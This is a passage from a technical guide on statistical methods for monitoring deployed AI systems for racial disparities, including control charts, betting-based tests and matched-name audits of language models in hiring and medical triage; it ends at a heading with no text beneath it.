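Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *p̄* is their average.

| True selection rates | People needed in each group | Time needed at 100 a month from each group | Chance of detection from one month's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | about 270 | 2.7 months | 40% |
| 60% and 54% | about 1,070 | 10.7 months | 14% |

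Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Adding White applicants reduces the number of Black applicants needed, but only to about half the figures in the table, however many are added. With nine White applicants for every Black applicant, the test needs about 150 Black applicants to detect the larger gap and about 590 to detect the smaller one.

Error rates take even longer to check. A false negative rate counts only people who had the outcome, so if 20% of patients fall ill, a group of 100 patients a month provides 20 usable cases. Collecting 270 would take more than a year.

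### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For twelve independent monthly tests of a system with no disparity, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

Adding each month's data to the old data and retesting the whole set does not solve the problem. The formula no longer applies because those tests are not independent, but anyone who keeps testing will still eventually find a significant result, even in a perfectly fair system.

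The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each uses a level of about 0.4%, and detecting the 12-point gap in one month's data takes about 470 people in each group instead of 270. A monitor with no end date has no fixed number of tests to divide by. Halving the level each time keeps the total from exceeding 5%, but by the twelfth month the level is 0.05 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.00001, and the test will miss all but very large gaps. The methods below avoid this by combining evidence across periods.

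### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to ignore. After each period *t*, it calculates:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*S*ₜ − *μ*₀) − *κ*)

*S*ₜ is the gap in that period, *μ*₀ is the baseline gap, and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually set to half the change the checker wants to detect. The chart starts at zero and raises an alarm when *C*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*.

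Suppose the normal gap between White and Black applicants is 2 points, the allowance is 3 and the threshold is 20.

| Month | Gap (points) | Gap − 2 − 3 | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 | 24 (alarm) |

With 100 people in each group, a monthly gap has to be almost 14 points to be significant by itself. None of these gaps is that large, but four high months in a row are enough to raise an alarm. The chart detects only a gap that widens against Black applicants. A second chart with the signs reversed can detect a change in the other direction.

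The threshold controls the trade-off between false alarms and missed disparities. The figures below use a standard approximation and again assume 100 people a month from each group and selection rates of about 60%. The monthly test raises an alarm when the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors above the baseline.

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 12-point widening | Average time to detect a 6-point widening |
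|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monthly test | 40 months | 2.4 months | 7.3 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 77 months | 2.8 months | 6.8 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 30 | 296 months | 3.9 months | 10 months |

The chart with a threshold of 20 raises about half as many false alarms as the monthly test and detects real disparities about as quickly. Raising the threshold to 30 almost eliminates false alarms but delays real ones. Where a missed disparity could lead to deaths, as in a hospital, the lower threshold is probably better, provided someone has time to investigate the extra alarms.

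These calculations assume that the checker knows how much the gap normally varies. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested what happens when the checker has to estimate this variation. They simulated patients for 16 diseases and tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. Each window held 1,200 patients, and they used the first eight windows to set the baseline and the alarm threshold. From the twentieth window onwards, they made the simulated model miss more ill patients in the disadvantaged group.

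The random draw of patients had far more effect than the disease on whether the chart missed this change or raised a false alarm. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients does not transfer to another. This test used simulated patients and compared insurance groups, not racial groups, but the problem is likely to be general. An estimate of normal variation from only eight windows can easily be half or one and a half times the true value, which makes the threshold wrong by the same factor.

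A deployer with old data can check its threshold by randomly shuffling the group labels and running the chart on the shuffled data. Shuffling removes any real disparity, so every alarm is false. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how often false alarms would occur.

### Testing by betting

A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its threshold. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that keeps the chance of *ever* raising one below a chosen limit *α*, even if the checker runs it after every decision and never stops.

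The test works like a series of bets by someone who suspects the system is unfair. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each round uses one decision from each group, with *Y* equal to 1 for a person the system selects and 0 for a person it rejects. Wealth then changes as follows:

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + *λ*ₜ(*Y*ₜ(White) − *Y*ₜ(Black))]

The bettor chooses the stake *λ*ₜ, between −0.5 and 0.5, before seeing the two decisions. A positive stake is a bet that the system favours White applicants. If *λ*ₜ is 0.25, the bettor's wealth grows by 25% when the system selects the White applicant and rejects the Black one, and shrinks by 25% in the opposite case. If both applicants get the same decision, the bettor's wealth does not change.

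The test declares a disparity when wealth reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the two groups have equal selection rates, gains and losses cancel out on average, however the bettor chooses the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that wealth ever reaches 20. If the bettor stops at that point, average wealth is at least 20 × *q*. Average wealth in a fair game cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so *q* is at most 1/20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any number of rounds and whenever the checker looks, so the checker can stop at any time, including as soon as the result becomes convincing.

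With selection rates of 60% and 48%, a bettor who knew the best constant stake (about 0.24) would need roughly 210 pairs to reach 20. With rates of 60% and 54%, a bettor who knew the best stake would need about 820. In practice, the method needs more pairs because it has to learn the stake from earlier rounds.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data, using models whose true positive rates differed between groups, which violates equality of opportunity. The gap was about 0.03 in the credit data and 0.06 in the insurance data. They compared the method with a standard permutation test repeated on each new batch of data, either without correcting for repeated testing or with the significance level halved each time.

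- **Without correction:** the repeated test was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false alarm rate of roughly half or more.
- **With correction:** it was generally slower than betting at the same false alarm rate.
- **After a change of model:** the researchers used a fair model for the first 400 rounds and then switched to an unfair one. Betting kept its guarantee, while even the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its intended false alarm rate.
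- **With uneven samples:** they drew people from some regions more often than others and reweighted the results. Betting took longer but stayed within its limit and still beat the permutation test.

The basic version treats any difference as unfair. To allow a tolerated gap *ε*, the bettor splits the starting money between two games, one for each direction, and subtracts *ε* from the difference in each round. The test declares a violation when the money in either game reaches 2/*α*, or 40, times its starting stake. This version is usually more useful for a deployed system.

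Groups rarely arrive in neat pairs. If 20 White applicants apply between two Black applicants, the method waits and bets on their average.

Betting is less suited to detecting a change late in a system's life. During a long fair period, losing bets may reduce wealth to 0.1, for example, so it then has to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold to raise an alarm. At the same growth rate, that takes almost twice as long. A gap that opens and then closes may also go unnoticed. Restarting the test with each new model version helps, but each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm.

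### Running estimates with error bounds

An alarm does not tell a manager how large the gap is. Runtime monitors give an estimate after every decision, with a margin of error. In a lending example from Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, the monitor keeps a running average of the difference in loan approvals between two groups. After *t* pairs of decisions, the margin on each side is:

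Valid at one chosen time: *ε* = √[*σ*² ln(2/*δ*) ÷ 2*t*]

Valid at all times: *ε* = (1/*t*) √{1.064 *σ*²*t* × [2 ln(π ln(*σ*²*t*) ÷ √6) + ln(2/*δ*)]}

The permitted chance of error is *δ*. The difference between two decisions can range from −1 to 1, so *σ* is 2. The second formula requires *σ*²*t* to be above 1, which is true from the first pair. In the table, *δ* is 5%, and the ordinary interval assumes selection rates of about 60%.

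| Pairs of decisions | Ordinary 95% interval | Margin valid at one time | Margin valid at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±14 points | ±27 points | ±58 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points | ±9 points | ±19 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.7 points | ±6 points |

The ordinary interval is right for a yearly report planned in advance, but misleading for someone who checks the figure every day. As Cano and colleagues explain, a monitor with only a small chance of error at each moment will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. The margin that is valid at all times avoids this problem but is very wide when there is little data, partly because its formula assumes that decisions vary as much as possible.

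The estimate is also an average over the whole history, on the assumption that the underlying rates stay the same. If a system treats two groups equally for two years and a 12-point gap then opens, the running average six months later is only 2.4 points. The deployer should restart the estimate at each model update and use a control chart alongside it.

Henzinger and colleagues also built a version for systems in which past events affect later decisions in ways the monitor cannot see. This version requires a limit on how long those effects last. In a simulated lending example with a very cautious limit, reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 would have taken about a trillion observations. The guarantee is therefore useless in practice for such systems unless the deployer can justify a much tighter limit.

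FairMon takes a simpler approach. The user writes the fairness rule in a short specification, which can cover a sliding window or the whole history, and the tool plots the rates and marks each violation in red. The graph is easy to follow, but the alarm depends on the estimate alone, without a margin of error. Its "confidence" setting does not measure statistical confidence. It sets how strongly the tool pulls early estimates towards a value that the user expects:

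Smoothed rate = (number selected + *γk*) ÷ (number assessed + *k*)

Here *γ* is the expected rate and *k* is the setting. With *γ* = 0.5 and *k* = 24, a group whose first three applicants all fail has a smoothed rate of 44% instead of zero. This prevents many early false alarms, but it can hide real gaps in small groups. If the system selects 60% of 500 White applicants and 40% of 20 Black applicants, raising *k* to 100 shrinks the 20-point gap to 10 points.

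Smoothing does not guarantee a low false alarm rate either. Baumeister and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds of university admissions with 100 applicants each, using an algorithm designed to accept men and women at equal rates in the long run. With *k* = 54 and a tolerated gap of 8.5 points, the monitor still raised 1,031 alarms. They recommend choosing both settings by running similar simulations with the number of applicants expected in the real system.

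### Audits that stop early

An outside auditor may be allowed to send test cases to the system but not to watch its stream of decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that sends cases one at a time and stops when the evidence is clear. After each answer, the audit compares how well two explanations fit the results so far, a gap within the tolerance and a gap above it. It passes the system if the first explanation fits much better, fails it if the second does, and otherwise sends another case.

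The tests used models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries. The groups were men and women, not racial groups. The table shows averages over 20 runs for one model on each dataset.

| Dataset and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts using the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100% |
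| California census, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| California census, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 95% |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

For the largest gap, the audit needed 191 queries instead of 4,000. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, since an auditor who expected a gap of 17 points would have planned fewer than 4,000 queries. When the gap was closer to the tolerance, the audit used many more queries and often reached no verdict, which counts as incorrect in the table. It never gave the wrong verdict in these four cases.

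Access to the model's raw scores reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708 in the second case, but it did not reliably help with true positive rates. An audit of scores also tests something slightly different, because two groups can have different average scores and still be selected equally often. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact limit on the error rate, so an auditor who needs one for a formal finding should use the betting method instead. If the early-stopping audit ends without a verdict, the auditor should report it as inconclusive, not as a pass.

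### Late outcomes

A monitor can calculate selection rates as soon as decisions are made, but it needs outcomes to calculate error rates. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so nobody can confirm a false positive until two years after the score. Baumeister and colleagues replayed the Florida data in date order with a tolerance of 10 points. The gap in false positive rates between Black and White defendants exceeded that tolerance less than a month after the first two-year results arrived.

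They argue that the initial wait matters little because such tools stay in use for a long time. This seems too generous, because courts would have used the scores for two years before the first alarm, and the wait would start again after any later change to the tool. The log has to record which version produced each score, since an alarm may concern a model that the provider has already replaced.

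Counting outcomes as soon as they arrive distorts the error rates. A new arrest can appear after a week, but confirming that there was none takes two years, so an early count includes too high a share of people who reoffended. The monitor should follow everyone for the same length of time and count them only when that period ends. Meanwhile, it can track selection rates, average scores and earlier signs of trouble, such as missed loan payments after three months. These can justify an investigation but cannot replace the final error rates.

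### Outcomes seen only for people who were selected

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. Cano and colleagues point out that the usual textbook version of the lending example assumes the bank learns this for every applicant, including those it rejects. A real monitor that relies on this assumption can miss a large disparity.

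Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, and 90% of borrowers in each group repay. To learn how many applicants below its cut-off would also repay, the lender approves one in 20 of them at random. Each of these borrowers represents 20 applicants below the cut-off.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers above the cut-off | 540 | 360 |
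| Applicants below the cut-off | 400 | 600 |
| Randomly approved, and number who repaid | 20, of whom 8 repaid | 30, of whom 18 repaid |
| Estimated good borrowers below the cut-off | 8 × 20 = 160 | 18 × 20 = 360 |
| Share of good borrowers below the cut-off | 160 ÷ 700 = 23% | 360 ÷ 720 = 50% |

The cut-off excludes about half of the good Black borrowers and less than a quarter of the good White ones. These estimates are rough because they depend on only 50 loans. The plausible range is about 41% to 56% for Black applicants and 12% to 31% for White applicants, so the disparity is still clear.

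Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses it in CUSUM charts for medical models, where a prediction can change a patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. The method can also work without deliberate randomness, but only if every kind of person has some chance of each decision and people with the same recorded characteristics are comparable whichever decision they received. A strict cut-off violates the first condition because nobody below it gets a loan. The second is doubtful if loan officers make exceptions for applicants who impress them in person.

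Random approvals cost money, and in some settings random decisions would be unethical. For example, a court should not jail people at random to improve its data. A lender can limit the cost by randomly approving only applicants just below the cut-off, but it then learns nothing about those further down.

### Many groups at once

Each additional group, job or site is another chance for a false alarm. A company that runs the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 20 for each of 20 independent jobs should expect a false alarm about every four months. It can raise the thresholds, or use the charts only to decide where to look and then check each alarm against new data.

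Reporting the largest gap between any two groups is especially likely to raise false alarms. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) defines unfairness as this gap and keeps the direction of each gap, so the result shows which group is worse off. Six groups form 15 pairs. If the underlying selection rate is 60% for every group and each group has 100 people, the largest of the 15 gaps will still average about 12 percentage points by chance. The monitor has to compare the largest gap with what chance would produce, not with zero.

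Betting can be extended to several groups by using several games. For five groups, Chugg and colleagues compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. This takes four games, and each has to reach 4/*α*, or 80, instead of 20 to raise an alarm. The order of the groups matters. If the selection rates are 60%, 57%, 54%, 51% and 48%, neighbouring groups differ by only 3 points, while the first and last differ by 12. Detecting a 3-point gap takes roughly 16 times as much data as detecting a 12-point gap. Comparing each group with one large reference group also takes four games and would find the 12-point gap much sooner.

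An auditor may not know in advance which group is badly served. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests methods that use each result to choose which cases to examine next and still let the auditor stop at any time. One experiment looked for groups making up at least 5% of cases on which a language model did poorly at analysing clinical notes. Choosing cases this way could save a lot of expert labelling, but a group found this way may be defined by writing style or illness rather than race.

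### Very small groups

A group with five cases a month would take four and a half years to supply 270. The lack of an alarm for such a group is almost no evidence of fairness, so the report should give the smallest gap that the check could probably have detected. Roy and colleagues calculate this from the number of people in the smallest group who had the outcome, *n*₊:

Smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*₊]

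The 2.8 corresponds to 80% power at the 5% level, and *p* is a typical rate, which they set at 0.3. In their simulation, the smallest racial group had about nine ill patients on average, so only gaps of at least about 60 percentage points were reliably detectable. When they split patients by both race and insurance, the smallest group had about three ill patients, and the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of more than 100 points, which is impossible.

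Extreme treatment can be detected from only a few decisions. If a system normally selects 60% of applicants, the probability that it would reject all ten applicants from a group by chance is about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰). But the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 31%, so the deployer knows there is a serious problem but not exactly how large it is.

### Choosing a method

| Data available | Suitable method | Main weakness |
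|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 cases a month from the smallest group | Yearly totals with intervals, and a review of individual cases | Misses all but large gaps |
| About 20 to 500 cases a month | CUSUM on monthly or quarterly selection rates | Needs a reliable baseline |
| The same volume, with a formal finding at stake | Betting with a tolerated gap | Can be slow if the gap opens late |
| Thousands of cases a month | Running estimate valid at all times, restarted at each update, plus CUSUM | Wide margins at first |
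| No stream, only permission to send queries | Early-stopping audit | Often inconclusive near the tolerance |

The volumes are rough guides. For most employers and lenders, a CUSUM chart of selection rates is a sensible start because it is simple, works with monthly totals and doesn't require outcome data. It can also use totals based on estimated race, although errors in those estimates carry over into the chart. Betting is harder to use with estimated race because each round needs a decision about someone known to belong to each group. Deployers that can observe outcomes should add a separate check of error rates, perhaps once a year, when enough cases have completed follow-up.

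## Probing a live system with matched inputs

Real applicants differ in many ways besides race, so monitoring can show that two groups fare differently without showing why. A matched-input test gives the system the same case twice and changes only a signal of race or ethnicity, such as the name at the top of a CV. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the signal caused the difference. The test needs no outcome labels and no data on anyone's race, and testers can run thousands of cases even on a system with few real users. It tests for disparate treatment and can easily miss disparate impact.

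### From job applications to language models

Social scientists and government agencies have tested employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years, usually calling the method a "correspondence experiment". In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. The CVs with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 points among applications to the same employer.

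If a language model keeps no memory between sessions, a checker can test it in separate sessions with CVs that are identical except for the name. An employer who received both CVs would probably notice the duplication.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a CV and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers removed the identifying details and made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Each combination had its own pool of 20 full names. The models then rated the versions from 1 to 5.

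The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. The models are now old, but the procedure is still a good template.

### How to run the test

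1. Draw realistic cases from past applications or patient notes, and include many borderline ones. A very strong candidate gets a yes under any name.
2. Choose a signal that the system's real inputs contain.
3. Show the signal to people from the country where the system operates, ask which group it suggests, and drop any version they often misread.
4. Pair every case with every group, draw the names at random and shuffle the order of the requests.
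5. Send some identical versions twice, to learn how often the system changes its answer when the input stays the same.
6. Analyse the results by name and by case as well as by call.
7. Rerun the same core of cases on a schedule, such as every quarter, and after each change to the model, the instructions or the settings. Keep the cases private so that no provider can train on them.

The requests should pass through the whole deployed system. Testing the model alone leaves out the deployer's instructions and the surrounding software, which may delete names before the input reaches the model. The deployer must also flag the invented applicants so that they never reach a recruiter's shortlist or the next model's training data. If recruiters make the final decision, the test covers only the output they receive, not how they use it.

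Prompt details that seem irrelevant can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave CVs to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, with an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt contained few other details, the models treated Black and White candidates almost equally. When it also gave a company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black and female candidates. A checker should therefore copy the deployer's real job description and instructions word for word.

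### Choosing the signal

| Signal | Where it fits | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | CVs, loan and rental applications | Impressions of class, age or immigration |
| Stated race | Medical notes, forms with a race field | How cautious the model is |
| Dialect | Chatbots, voice systems, essay marking | Tone and formality |
| Affiliation, such as a college | CVs without names | Prestige, region, experience |
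| Photograph | Online profiles, identity checks | Apparent age, expression, lighting |

Different signals of a user's race can lead to different conclusions about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, earlier chat messages or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers.

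The way the researchers signalled race affected the pattern of answers more than which race they signalled. When the kind of signal was the same, the changes in answers for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98. For users of the same race with different kinds of signal, the correlation was 0.66. The 0.98 does not prove equal treatment, because a correlation is unaffected by any shift that is the same for every question. Names and chat history mostly produced little or no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the gap also depended on the signal.

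Other experiments had similar results. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), stating a user's race and writing in a dialect had opposite effects on how readily two open models answered. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models favoured demographic groups less in moral dilemmas when prompts used a name instead of an explicit label. A likely reason is that training has taught models to be careful when a prompt mentions race outright.

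If the system's real inputs contain several signals of race or ethnicity, the checker should test each one separately as well as together. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of six ethnic groups and two genders. They changed the names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions of character together to match each combination. They used a single wording for each ethnic group's affiliations, so a difference between groups could come from that wording.

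In their perception check, four models recognised the race in the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions at least 98.5% of the time, but in the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and White versions therefore partly meant comparing an obvious race with no obvious race. In Gaebler and colleagues' test, by contrast, the models identified the intended race more than 90% of the time in most comparisons.

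To separate these signals for gender, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and combined male names and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and the reverse. Where the name and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in estimated salary, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The same design would work for race.

### Dialect

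In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had language models describe the writers of texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The models described the African American English writers with more negative traits and suggested less prestigious jobs for them. But the same models described Black people fairly positively when the prompt named their race.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* also tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 with 2,019 matched pairs of tweets. The models rated African American English lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation, and higher for aggression. Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap, which contradicts the earlier finding that models show less bias when race is explicit.

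All three of those models date from 2024. The best evidence on a newer one comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who included GPT-5.2 in their tests and found that dialect was one of the signals that often produced a gap. The problem probably persists, but there is little evidence on the models companies use now. A deployer whose users write or speak to the system should run its own dialect tests and have native speakers of the dialect check the wording, since a clumsy imitation would not show how the system responds to the real dialect.

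### A worked example

Suppose a checker sends 1,000 applications through a screening system twice, once with a White name and once with a Black name.

| | Black version recommended | Black version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White version recommended | 560 | 40 |
| White version rejected | 15 | 385 |

The name changed the decision in 55 pairs, 40 of them against the Black version and 15 against the White version. If the system ignored names and the differences were random, the 55 pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

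McNemar's statistic = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

Here *b* and *c* are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce a value of at least 11.4 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it, which gives 10.5.

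The net difference is (40 − 15) ÷ 1,000 = 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 points. This looks small next to the result of McNemar's test because it counts all 1,000 pairs, including the 945 in which the decision was the same, while the test uses only the other 55. The evidence that the system responds to names is therefore strong, even though changing the name alters few decisions.

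A 2.5-point gap matters more when the system is more selective. This one recommends 60% of White versions and 57.5% of Black versions, an impact ratio of 0.96. If it recommended only 50 White versions and 25 Black ones, with the same 40 and 15 disagreements, McNemar's statistic and the net difference would not change, but a Black name would halve an applicant's chance of being recommended.

Matching also greatly reduces the amount of data needed. About 690 pairs like these would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For the same chance with separate groups of real applicants, selected at rates of 60% and 57.5%, a checker would need about 6,100 people in each group.

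### Names, noise and order

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the checker used ten Black names, and one of them accounted for 27 of the 40 decisions against Black versions and 2 of the 15 in their favour. Decisions for the other nine names then split evenly, 13 against and 13 in favour. The system reacts to one name, perhaps because a notorious person shares it, and the results show no sign that it reacts to Black names in general. The checker can see this by listing the results by name. The checker should also calculate the margin of error with names and cases as the sampled units, rather than calls, as in Facchini's audit of investment decisions.

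Models also give different answers to identical inputs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical agent chose a different action in 8.7% of exact repeats. If the screening system above gives a different decision in 5% of exact repeats, most of the 55 disagreements are noise. The 5.5% rate of changed decisions would therefore not be evidence of bias by itself, but the 40 to 15 split still is, because noise should fall equally on both sides.

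McNemar's test can also miss an effect of names when the changes go in both directions. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the praise and criticism varied with the name, mostly in the extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions shifted in both directions and did not consistently disadvantage one group. If a change of name alters 100 decisions and 50 go each way, McNemar's statistic is zero. Comparing the 100 with the number that change in exact repeats would show whether the name has an effect beyond random variation.

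With more than two groups, it is easy to underestimate noise, because the range of random values tends to grow with their number. The right baseline for the range of scores across six groups is the range of six repeats of one version. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested six combinations of race and gender. An early draft reported a substantial disparity because the range of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two repeats of the same request. The range of six random values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact.

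The order in which candidates are listed can affect how a system ranks them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had models rank four candidates at a time and found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a position on average, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. They also nearly drew a false conclusion from unmatched applications. In one subset, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White names under reworded instructions, but the two groups of names were on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

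### Recent results in hiring

Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked for a yes or no answer. In this selection of their results, a positive gap means the model favoured White names.

| Model | Released | Gap in callbacks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
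| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 returned "yes" only for the White version in 953 pairs and only for the Black version in 443. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names (seven after correcting for testing 14 models) and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

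Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. Black candidates scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Extra data on ranking job candidates let them rule out a penalty of more than about 0.05 of a position. They had less data for lending and triage, where they could not rule out penalties of 0.13 and 0.23 of a position, respectively.

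Morla and colleagues found small effects in a few of their hiring tests, and White men's names scored lowest in each of those. Keita and colleagues' results for salary estimates depended on the model. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 comparisons between ethnic groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

Taken together, these tests suggest that current language models assessing CVs are more likely to show no detectable gap, or a small one in favour of minority candidates, than the penalty for Black names that many people expect. Favouring minority candidates is still disparate treatment, and it isn't a sensible correction for past discrimination, because the model has no information about how the employer treated earlier applicants. The size and direction of the gap vary so much between models that a deployer cannot rely on a test of someone else's model.

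### Recent results in medicine

In the largest experiment, Omar and colleagues in 2025 gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. The clinical details were identical across versions, and neither guidelines nor clinical reasoning justified the differences.

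Some hospitals may soon use teams of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested such teams on 120 cases built from real emergency records. In each team, five agents running the same model answered separately, then debated for two rounds, and a final step combined their views into one decision. The researchers changed only the patient's stated race and compared how urgent the system rated the case on a five-level scale.

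The table shows the agents' separate answers, before any debate. Each model has 1,440 paired readings.

| Model | Pairs that differed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The imbalance matters most because some of the differences are noise. A McNemar test on these counts would overstate the certainty, since the 1,440 readings come from only 120 cases. But the imbalance was in the same direction in every model.

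Debate between agents did not remove the gap. Wang and colleagues combined the five models with four communication patterns, and in all 20 combinations the team's final decision was on average more urgent for Black patients. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 patients in every 100 up by one level. They also report that for every model, at least one pattern widened the gap. This claim is weaker because the increases were at most about 0.03 of a level and the researchers did not test whether chance could explain them.

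Removing every mention of race before the final step made little difference, because the agents' earlier scores already reflected it. A checker therefore has to change the original input and compare the final decisions. Reading the agents' explanations is no substitute, because in a rerun with written explanations, 62 of 720 pairs ended in different decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

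Giving one group more urgent care can cause harm, even if doctors have often undertreated that group. An emergency department has limited staff, so moving some patients up the queue makes others wait longer, and unnecessary tests carry risks.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations for racial differences in pain care. They used 56 cases and signalled race by an explicit label or by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, and they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less conclusive because, in the smaller of their two studies, they could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

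The configurations differed far more from each other. The White male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration. A hospital that switches models could drastically change patients' treatment without creating any racial gap. The pain results show that a finding for one clinical task may not hold for another. They do not contradict the triage results, since the tasks were different and the triage gaps were small.

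### Can a model recognise the test?

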